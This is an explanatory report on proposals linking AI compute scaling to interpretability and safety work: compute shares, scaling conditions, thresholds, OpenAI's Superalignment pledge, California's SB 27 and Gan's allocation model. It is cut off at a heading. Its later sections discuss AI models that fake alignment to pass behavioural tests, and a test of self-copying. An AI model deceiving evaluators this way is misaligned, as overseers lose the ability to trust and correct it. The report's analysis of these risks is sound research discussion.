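# Tying AI model scaling to interpretability work: compute shares, conditions on scaling and transparency thresholds

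## What is being linked: training compute, interpretability and outside access

Large AI models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer sets during training. Developers make these models more capable largely by scaling them up, which means training bigger networks on more data with more computing power. Their understanding of how the trained networks work has grown more slowly. Some policy proposals try to tie scaling to understanding, so that a developer who uses more computing power also takes on some duty to understand the resulting model, or at least to let outsiders examine it.

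Some of these proposals specifically concern interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings instead of only from its outputs. Many refer more broadly to "safety compute", the computing power used for all safety research, including interpretability.

### Counting training compute

People in the field use "compute" to mean either hardware or the amount of calculation the hardware does. Training compute has the second meaning. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed.

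For language models a short formula gives a good estimate. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, derive the formula from the cost of handling a single token. Running the token through the network (the forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much, so four more operations per parameter. That makes six operations for every parameter and every token:

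C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute C, in FLOP, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. According to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), this is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP that California and New York use.

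That case is close to a real one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for it from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allows for things like very long training texts, a gap of about 6%. The main source of error is the parameter count. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any given token, so N for these models should include only the active parameters.

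A second method estimates compute from hardware use and needs no knowledge of the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that peak they actually reached. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give the example of a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at half their peak, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers may use either method if they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, mainly because it is simple, works for any training technique and lets a company keep its training methods private.

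Neither formula specifies which calculations count towards the total. For the EU threshold, the European Commission counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the generation of private synthetic data. It lets developers leave out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate probing for bad behaviour) because these diagnose a model without making it more capable. Developers could presumably leave out interpretability work on a finished model for the same reason, so this work would not bring them closer to the threshold. Safety training is harder to classify. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting it because techniques that make a model safer can also make it more capable.

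### What more compute buys

Compute interests policymakers because of scaling laws, formulas that researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs. They relate a model's size, data and compute to its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The overall loss is the average over all the words in the test text. Lower is better: a probability of 0.5 for the right word gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.

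Scaling laws predict that loss falls smoothly as compute, parameters and data grow together, and that each further improvement requires multiplying the compute. They predict what a model will be able to do much less reliably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, where the smaller models scored close to zero and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. The article argues that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. A falling loss also does not show whether anyone can explain how the model works.

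*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced ones, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the difference between the EU's threshold and California's, in about 17 months. As of mid-2026, the largest training run of publicly known size was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly fourteen times the worked case above.

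OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found a break in the trend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this came from extra compute and how much from better methods, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

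### Looking inside a model

Programmers write the behaviour of an ordinary program. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that training a neural network is more like growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Inside the trained model are enormous tables of numbers. Testing the model from outside helps, but it is weakest at detecting deception, which Amodei compares to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests that interpretability could also have more everyday uses, such as helping developers correct outdated facts in a model, remove secrets it has memorised, and block "jailbreaks", the prompts that get round its safety training.

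The basic unit of much of this work is the feature, a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. In early image models, researchers found single neurons (the network's small computing units) that responded to cars or to wheels. In language models, a few neurons had a clear meaning, but Amodei recalls that the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. This is called superposition. The network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so researchers can't identify the concepts by examining neurons one at a time.

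Researchers can untangle the jumble with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained on recordings of the first network's activity. It learns to rebuild each recording as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. In symbols, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where x is the recorded activity, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and nearly all the a's are zero. Because only a few patterns can be active together, each tends to represent one recognisable thing. Anthropic found over 30 million of these patterns, called features, in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and used an AI system to label them. One stood for hedging or hesitating, another for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge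 in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature influences the model's output and doesn't just happen to fit its label.

Circuits are groups of features that work together, and they show the steps a model takes from a question to an answer. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". So the model seems to use an intermediate step here rather than simply recall a stored answer. When Amodei wrote his essay in 2025, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

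To build a probe, a researcher first picks a concept, such as whether a statement is true, and collects a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples. The researcher then records the model's internal activity on each example and trains a very simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from that activity. If the probe does well on new examples, the information is present in the model. Probes take little compute to train and run, which makes them attractive for monitoring a model in use. However, a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, and its success does not prove that the model uses the information.

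### Black-box and white-box access

All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which developers have for their own models but outsiders usually lack. With black-box access, a person can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a paying customer does. This is enough to run a benchmark, try jailbreaks, or check whether the model will help with a dangerous request. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity, so an outsider can also train probes and sparse autoencoders, trace circuits, or retrain the model to see what it can do without its safety training.

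With intermediate levels of access, a developer might show an auditor the probabilities behind each output, or offer fine-tuning through an interface that never reveals the weights. Developers have reason to prefer these arrangements, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some checks require access to more than the weights. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss how a company could game a limit on loss by making its model look worse at prediction than it is. To catch this, they write, auditors would need to read the training algorithms and datasets, for example.

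### Three kinds of link

The proposals tie compute to understanding in three different ways. Here is an invented example of each:

- Share rule: "The company will spend 10% of its compute on interpretability research."
- Scaling condition: "The company will not train a larger model until it can reliably detect deception in its current one from internal activity."
- Compute threshold: "Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must publish its safety tests and admit an outside auditor."

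A share rule sets the share of compute a company must devote to interpretability. The company keeps its promise by using that compute, whether or not its researchers learn anything. A scaling condition sets the result a company must achieve before it can scale further, however much or little it spends on getting there. A compute threshold determines who is covered. It doesn't require any particular spending or level of understanding, so its effect depends on the duties attached to it.

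Suppose a company has just trained the model in the worked case, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and plans a successor five times as large. Under the share rule, the company devotes a tenth of its compute to interpretability and the successor goes ahead on schedule. Under the scaling condition, the successor is delayed, possibly for a long time, until the deception test works. Under the threshold, the company must already provide the disclosure and undergo the audit for its current model, but it can start the next one. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have exempted the current model but covered the successor, at 1.8 × 10^26.

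In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone (quoted by Larsen and colleagues). This is a condition on scaling, but the limits are based on perplexity (loss in another form) and other measurements rather than compute. A cap on loss would also restrict improvements from better methods, which a cap on compute would allow, provided those improvements show up in text prediction. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan nevertheless welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss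 curve in reply.

The three can also work together. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as an easy first test for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A legislature could use the same test to decide which companies must follow a share rule, or which must meet a scaling condition before training a larger model.

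## The case for reserving a share of compute for interpretability and safety

The argument for reserving a share of compute starts with how an AI company divides up its chips. In a securities filing, Anthropic describes its compute as a "fungible pool" that it can shift between research, building new models, serving customers and internal needs, and says that demand has usually exceeded supply. The economist Li Gan quotes the filing and concludes that chip time spent on safety research neither serves customers nor advances the frontier (Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). So when safety researchers get more compute, the company has less for products or training runs.

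Supporters of share rules think competition discourages labs from spending compute on safety. A lab that gives up compute when its rivals don't will fall behind them, and safety research rarely produces anything customers would pay for soon. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case at a press conference in December 2026: "Nobody has the time, and companies are not willing to risk falling behind." White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports his claim that companies are largely skipping even basic safety practices. If every competitor had to set aside the same fraction, none would lose ground by doing so. This requires a rule that binds all of them, because one company's voluntary pledge wouldn't reduce the competitive pressure.

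The other two arguments are for making the rule a percentage. A fixed amount of compute soon becomes trivial at a company whose total keeps multiplying, whereas a percentage grows with the total without being renegotiated. An outsider could also check a percentage, unlike a claim to "take safety seriously", because an auditor with access to the right logs can add up chip-hours. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) argues that audited disclosures would let competitors and the public trust a company that says it is holding back.

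None of this reasoning is specific to interpretability. The schemes described below reserve compute or money for safety work as a whole, so a company could comply with any of them without doing interpretability experiments.

### What a fixed share does as compute grows

A simple formula covers the main ways in which safety effort could follow scale:

I = I₀ × (C / C₀)^α

Here C is all the compute a company uses in a year (and so not the training compute of a single model). I is the part that goes to interpretability or, in the actual schemes, to safety work in general. C₀ and I₀ are the starting values, and the exponent α sets how fast effort grows relative to compute. Dividing both sides by C gives the share, which changes in proportion to (C / C₀)^(α − 1). For a company that starts at 10%:

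| α | Effort after a tenfold rise in C | Share after a tenfold rise | Share after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2% | 1% |
| 1 | 10 times | 10% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times | 15.8% | 25% |

If a company's safety compute grows in proportion to its total compute raised to the power α, then α = 1 keeps the safety share fixed. At α = 0.5, after a tenfold increase in total compute, the company can truthfully announce that it has more than tripled its safety effort, even though the share has fallen by about two thirds. At α = 1.2 the share keeps rising, which can't go on forever. Starting from 10%, safety would take up all of the company's compute after a 100,000-fold increase in the total.

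The right share depends on how much harder interpretability work gets as models grow. If understanding a model built with ten times the compute takes ten times the effort, a fixed share is just enough to keep up. If it takes more than that, a company can keep to its fixed share and still understand less and less of what it builds. The percentages in the schemes below come from analogies, round numbers and judgments about what is politically possible, not from estimates of how quickly the work gets harder.

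### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known pledge to reserve a share of compute. On July 5, 2023, the company announced Superalignment, a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team was to be led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

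They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Interpretability would support this plan by helping to check that the system was safe. The team would automate the search for problematic behaviour and for problematic internals, and OpenAI called the second search "automated interpretability". In a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", but OpenAI did not say how much of the 20% would go to automated interpretability.

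OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounded, because "secured to date" fixed the base at July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then. The pledge comes to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company uses 100 units in the first year and doubles its use every year, the pledged compute falls from 5% of the total in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. In the formula, α is zero. The pledge therefore lacked the property that supporters of share rules value most, which is that the effort grows with the company.

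The pledge was also unclear about which compute counted. OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so compute used outside the Superalignment team could arguably count. But it described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current products, so it couldn't fairly have met the pledge by relabelling compute already used for that existing work.

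The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 and reassigned those who remained. Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its allocation came out of the company's ordinary compute budget, which management reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reassessments could ask for "flex" compute, but management routinely rejected the team's requests. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

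According to the same source, nobody ever settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or just 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

These sources were anonymous, many of them because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike wrote publicly after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five said access got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman; the sixth said it had been bad from the start. It is fairly safe to conclude that the team got much less than it expected. It is harder to prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, since the four years run until July 2027 and the compute didn't have to go to that team.

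The episode is good evidence for the claim that competition deprives safety work of resources. The team had a public promise behind it and a co-founder at its head, and it still lost out in the quarterly budget. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute, which suggests that the allocation depended more on internal politics than on the promise. The episode also counts against the idea that a percentage is easy to check, because OpenAI's pledge specified a base and a period but not how the company would spread the compute over the four years, which teams' work would count or who would add it up.

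### A third of budgets, a quarter of compute

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, and a group of colleagues called for a larger share. According to Gan's summary, they want safety, together with work on ethical use, to get no less than one third of spending on AI R&D. Safety again has a broad meaning here, broader than in OpenAI's pledge, which treated problems such as bias and disinformation as separate work. The base is also different, because an R&D budget covers salaries as well as chips and excludes the cost of serving customers.

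Safety's share depends a lot on whether it is measured against all compute or only R&D compute. Gan imagines a lab that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety then has 5% of all compute but 9% of R&D compute (5 out of 55). If the lab applied the one-third rule to its R&D compute, safety would get about 18% of the total, so a third of R&D compute may be a weaker demand than a quarter of all compute.

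In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four policy options in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper responded to an open letter, signed a week earlier by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, that asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. One option would require a company to spend, for example, at least 70% of its compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on "transparent safety" work. This would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training new models. Safety would get at least five sixths of the compute that doesn't serve customers.

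The main purpose of these minimums is to slow AI development, and the safety research they support is a second benefit. This argument is different from the one that safety teams have too little compute. A rule that took the 25% from compute used to serve customers, and none from other research, would give safety teams just as much compute but wouldn't slow development.

Lifland and colleagues would require the research to be transparent because auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and companies would have a strong incentive to obscure the difference. Auditors would instead check that all code and outputs from the reserved compute were public, with limited exceptions. A company could still use the compute to make its models more capable, but its competitors would see the results, and anyone could spot a flagrant abuse. Interpretability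 research should fit this rule fairly well, since researchers already publish a lot of it. It would fit less well where the findings show how to get around a model's safeguards, but the exceptions are presumably meant for cases like that.

The government would also measure how capable the companies' models were becoming and adjust the minimums in response. Lifland and colleagues say they worked out the proposals in "the better part of a week", and they treat 70% and 25% only as examples.

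By November the Project was putting more weight on a cap on capabilities R&D. Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an auditor verify it, and then shift compute out of capabilities R&D. In their illustration, capabilities R&D falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. R&D that doesn't add to capabilities, which includes safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. By their rough estimate, a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. Such a cap doesn't guarantee safety researchers any compute, because a company could comply by giving all the freed compute to customers.

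### The forum proposal for 25% by 205 ECI points

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks for something much milder than the August plan, and attaches it to a trigger. The trigger is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks to compare models' general ability. Companies would commit to spending 25% of their compute on safety in general by the time models reach 205 points, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169.

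The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety accounts for at least 20–30% of the capital cost of many plants, by ptd's reading of industry sources. The ECI score of 205 seems to come from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, at $700 billion, and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. A rise of 5 ECI points used to accompany a doubling of the length of task that AI models can complete, and ptd assumes that it also doubles the danger. The 36 points from 169 to 205 are then 7.2 doublings, or a factor of about 147. Multiplying the Binance damage by that factor gives $440–880 billion, with Chernobyl's $700 billion near the middle of the range.

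ptd calls the doubling assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and the result depends on it heavily. If danger doubled every 10 points instead of every 5, models at 205 would be only 12 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, and the 147-fold level would come at 241 points. Nothing in the link between ECI and task length shows how either relates to damage. The nuclear analogy has a weakness of its own. A power company that spends a quarter of its capital on safety is mostly buying things engineers know how to build, like containment structures and backup cooling. An AI company that spends a quarter of its compute on safety is buying research, and research may not work. The nuclear figure shows that an industry can carry a burden of this size and stay in business, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show that 25% would make AI safe.

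ptd doesn't claim that it would. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210 points, so the commitment would take effect just before that, and ptd concedes that 25% at such a late stage looks like "a bad joke" next to the plans that hold research to under 20% of compute. The hope is that companies might really agree to it, and that having a concrete trigger and a concrete number in place would make stricter rules easier to introduce later.

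### California's SB 27

The first of these ideas to reach a legislature is in California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is among the bill's sponsors. White reports that lawmakers will take it up in the session that starts in earnest on January 4, 2027.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two mechanisms in the bill that would start on April 1, 2027. The first would cap the percentage of its compute that a "very large frontier developer" may use for frontier AI R&D, including training, experiments and running AI agents. A very large frontier developer is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on such R&D in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is a waiting period during which a developer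 could test a new model or sell access to it but could not use it to automate AI research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait, and it exempts models below 10^25 FLOP from both mechanisms.

From July 2027, the bill would allow, but not require, the governor's Office of Emergency Services to set a minimum amount of compute that developers must use for safety in general. The agency would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's news digest *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Even if the bill passes unchanged, no company would have to use compute for safety research until the agency set that minimum. Until then, the R&D cap would limit capability work, but companies could put the freed compute to any other use.

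Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, but the bill requires independent checks of those reports only from October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Penalties would be civil, consisting of court orders and fines of up to $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. Lifland and colleagues think enforcement is too weak and too slow. They also worry that big developers could get research done by startups, whose use of the developers' models would not count towards the cap. They still support the bill and hope it might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". They are not neutral, since they have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

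Others in and around the industry have been surprisingly warm towards the bill, given that it aims to slow the industry down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses it while admitting that a year earlier the risk of clumsy implementation would have been a reason to oppose it, and lists an OpenAI employee and a DeepMind researcher among its supporters. The commentator Roon had mixed feelings because of the fractional compute caps. A bigger threat to the bill may come from Washington. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft of a federal law that would override state rules on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced that draft either.

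### Gan's model of who should pay

Extra compute for safety research has to come from other uses. The AI Futures Project would take most of it from capability research. Gan uses a mathematical model to examine whether it should come from customers instead. The model covers safety research as a whole, particularly research that prevents an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

The model follows one lab through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts. At full speed this takes 18 months. Throughout, the lab keeps the split described earlier (50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers), while its total compute doubles every six months. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

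dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where x is the share of compute in capability research and K is total compute. The factor φ(F) grows tenfold over the period, because more capable models do research faster. The square root builds in diminishing returns: halving the research share slows progress to about 71% of its former pace. Since the lab's compute keeps growing, that delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

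Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at the monthly rate

dS/dt = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)]

where s is the safety share. At the starting share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute (the lab might learn by studying models already in use), and the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.

The danger at any moment is then

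hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the risk of having a model of that capability around for another month, during which people might misuse it or it might act against its developers' intentions. The term k(F) is the risk of each further step in capability, however slowly the lab takes it. Safety knowledge reduces both. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is 75% at full speed.

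A regulator tries to minimize that probability within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the lab.

Suppose all the extra compute for safety comes from customers. Their share can fall from 45% to about 35% before they hit the limit, which raises safety's share from 5% to just under 15%. If the lab holds those shares constant, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The lab does better if it puts more compute into safety early. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and cuts back to 5% by the halfway point in capability, which lowers the probability to 51% with the same loss to customers. Moving compute to safety early takes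 less from customers because the lab's compute and models are still modest, and the knowledge gained protects against nearly all of the danger to come. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the same kind of schedule lowers it to 14%.

Taking the compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. Each percentage point of compute taken from research therefore cuts 25% more hazard than a point taken from customers. But it also delays the finished AI, which hurts customers too. How much they lose depends on what happens to the research chips once the takeoff period ends. If those chips can switch to serving customers straight away, finishing early is very valuable and the compute should come from customers. If they can't switch, delay does little harm and some should come from research too.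 The break-even point is where customers end up with 63.5% of all compute.

That answer depends on the inputs. If the budget is three times as large, customers have already given up so much compute that research becomes the better source, whatever happens to the chips afterwards. The same is true if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the lab's compute. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Under the model, research would therefore be the better source for Anthropic, although the 73% also includes free users and internal use.

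### What the model assumes and what it adds

The drop from 75% to 51% mostly reflects Gan's assumptions, as the paper makes clear. The 75% is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the learning rate of 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%, the Project's figure for a strict safety regime. Treating that regime as a pause was Gan's own decision. At this rate, about eight months of safety work at the 5% share halve all later danger, which is a very optimistic view of safety research. If safety research is less productive than that, the drop would be smaller. The drop from 25% to 14% doesn't independently confirm the result, because the model cuts the total hazard H by the same proportion, just under half, in both cases (from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second).

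Other assumptions are that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, that knowledge gained on weaker models works fully on stronger ones, that the lab does what the regulator says, and that the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute. The 50/5/45 split is also assumed, though the 5% is close to Anthropic's own measurement of about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026.

The findings about who should give up compute, and when, depend less on the starting probability. The break-even point stays at 63.5% when that probability changes from 75% to 25%. But the break-even point is very sensitive to how much customers value their last bit of compute. Research should give up compute in every case if the value of extra service tails off faster than Gan's square root function, and customers should if it tails off more slowly.

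The result about timing is probably the most useful for the share-rule debate. It counts against any constant share, and more strongly against ptd's proposal, under which the big increase comes shortly before AI outperforms top experts. In Gan's best schedule, the lab has returned to its minimum safety share long before then. In Gan's model, waiting could be better only if safety researchers learned so much more from advanced models than from early ones that their productivity more than tripled over the takeoff period. This may matter for interpretability, because a method that explains one AI model might not carry over to a much larger successor, and Gan's baseline assumes that it does.

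The model also offers less support than it appears to for the argument that safety compute grows automatically under a fixed share. In the equation for S, learning depends on the safety share, not on the amount of compute it represents. A lab that stays at 5% while its compute grows eightfold learns no faster than before. If that is realistic, the automatic growth only keeps safety research from slowing down, and a lab that wants to learn faster has to raise the share.

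Another of Gan's exercises gives fixed rules some support. A regulator must choose a constant rule before knowing how safety research works, and Gan tries 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, the regulator's rule is within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant rule on Gan's grid. In the other three, the worst loss is 5.9 points if the research chips can later serve customers, because the regulator would have chosen a larger safety share had it known that safety work improves capabilities.

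### Spending and understanding

A share rule measures only effort, so a company could meet it by training an enormous sparse autoencoder and never examining the millions of features it finds. The company could also favour whichever safety projects use the most compute. Probes are useful for monitoring but need so little compute that they would add almost nothing towards a 25% target, so the rule might even push a company away from some of the best work.

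Supporters mostly accept that compute shares are an imperfect way to reduce risk. Lifland and colleagues call their minimum shares "imperfect proxies" and would prefer a legal limit on risk itself, such as less than 1% existential risk per month, judged by outside assessors. They would introduce the shares before the risk limit because auditors could start checking compute now, while risk assessments are subjective and would take longer to set up. A regulator who wanted to reward understanding directly would face the same difficulty, since there is no accepted measure of how well anyone understands a model.

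The publication rule in the August plan partly addresses this problem. If a company has to release the code and outputs from its reserved compute, other researchers can judge the quality of the work, and a company that publishes poor work at least damages its reputation. SB 27 would require companies to publish how they divide their compute, which would show how much they used but little about what it produced.

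How serious the objection is depends on what limits safety research. People close to the team at OpenAI say the limit there was compute, because the researchers had ambitious ideas but couldn't get the chips to try them. A binding share would have helped them directly. More chips will do less for a lab that is short of good ideas or experienced researchers. Gan's equation partly accounts for this, since each extra percentage point of safety share has less effect than the one before.

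Interpretability also has to compete with other safety work for a general safety share. A company under pressure to show results may well prefer safety training or misuse filters, which improve a product it can sell, to slow work on how a model represents concepts. A separate minimum for interpretability would protect that work, but it would also lock in a judgment about which kind of safety research is most promising. OpenAI, for example, said when it made its pledge in 2023 that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially".

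## The case for scaling only as fast as models can be understood, and what labs' frameworks promise

Supporters of scaling conditions want a company's permission to scale to depend on research results rather than research spending. Their basic argument is that safety progress takes time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, Carlsmith (2026) argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next stage's models safe, and that if they keep moving on before they are ready, they will eventually build something they can't control.

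That argument covers all safety work. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made the case for understanding in particular, based on the problem of deception.

### Hubinger's understanding-based evaluations

OpenAI's report on GPT-4's risks included an outside group's test of whether the model could copy itself and survive on its own. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger (2023) welcomed tests like this as a way to measure what a model can do, but doubted that they could show whether a model is aligned, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intended.

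Capabilities and alignment differ here because of how training works. Fine-tuning a model on a task pushes it to do as well as it can, so hiding an ability would be hard, and Hubinger thinks it would take fairly advanced skill at manipulating its own training. A model that only pretends to share its developers' aims already does well on every test of good behaviour, so training doesn't push it to change. Hubinger's follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), keeps this distinction, saying that behavioural tests are probably fine for capabilities but that alignment is likely to require tests based on understanding the model.

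A deceptive model is hard to test because it can use its capabilities to pass. Hubinger suspects that catching such a model could be harder than training an honest one. If regulators made behavioural tests the official safety standard, labs that passed would have little reason to work on the problem of deception.

Hubinger would instead have evaluators examine the developer, which would have to show that it understands "what sort of model they got and why they got it". Evaluators would also run ordinary capability tests and demand more understanding of more capable models. They might require hardly any for a weak model, but a developer whose model could run a cyberattack by itself would have to show a lot, and would fail the evaluation if it couldn't, however well the model behaved.

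This is broader than a requirement for interpretability, since a developer could also pass by explaining convincingly how its training process produces an honest model. Hubinger explicitly doesn't ask that the standard be based on a model's internal mechanisms, because techniques change and a standard that is neutral between them would be easier to agree on. Hubinger thinks the public would find the demand reasonable, since people in other industries don't expect companies to deploy powerful systems they don't understand.

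An early proposal on the LessWrong forum relied more on compute, with two thresholds for the size of a training run. Above the lower one, government or international inspectors would test the model during training, using a fixed fraction of the run's compute, and could halt the run if the model looked too dangerous for the precautions in place. Above the upper one, nobody could train a model unless a supermajority of an expert board found the safety case convincing and every participating country agreed. Developers would have to count the compute behind any earlier model they built on, or used to generate training data, so they couldn't stay under a threshold by splitting the work into stages.

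Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in capability at the end of a pause, and would fall when someone found a more efficient way to train. The daily rise would weaken the proposal as a condition on scaling, because the thresholds would go up whether or not anyone had learned anything about the models below them.

### Amodei's race

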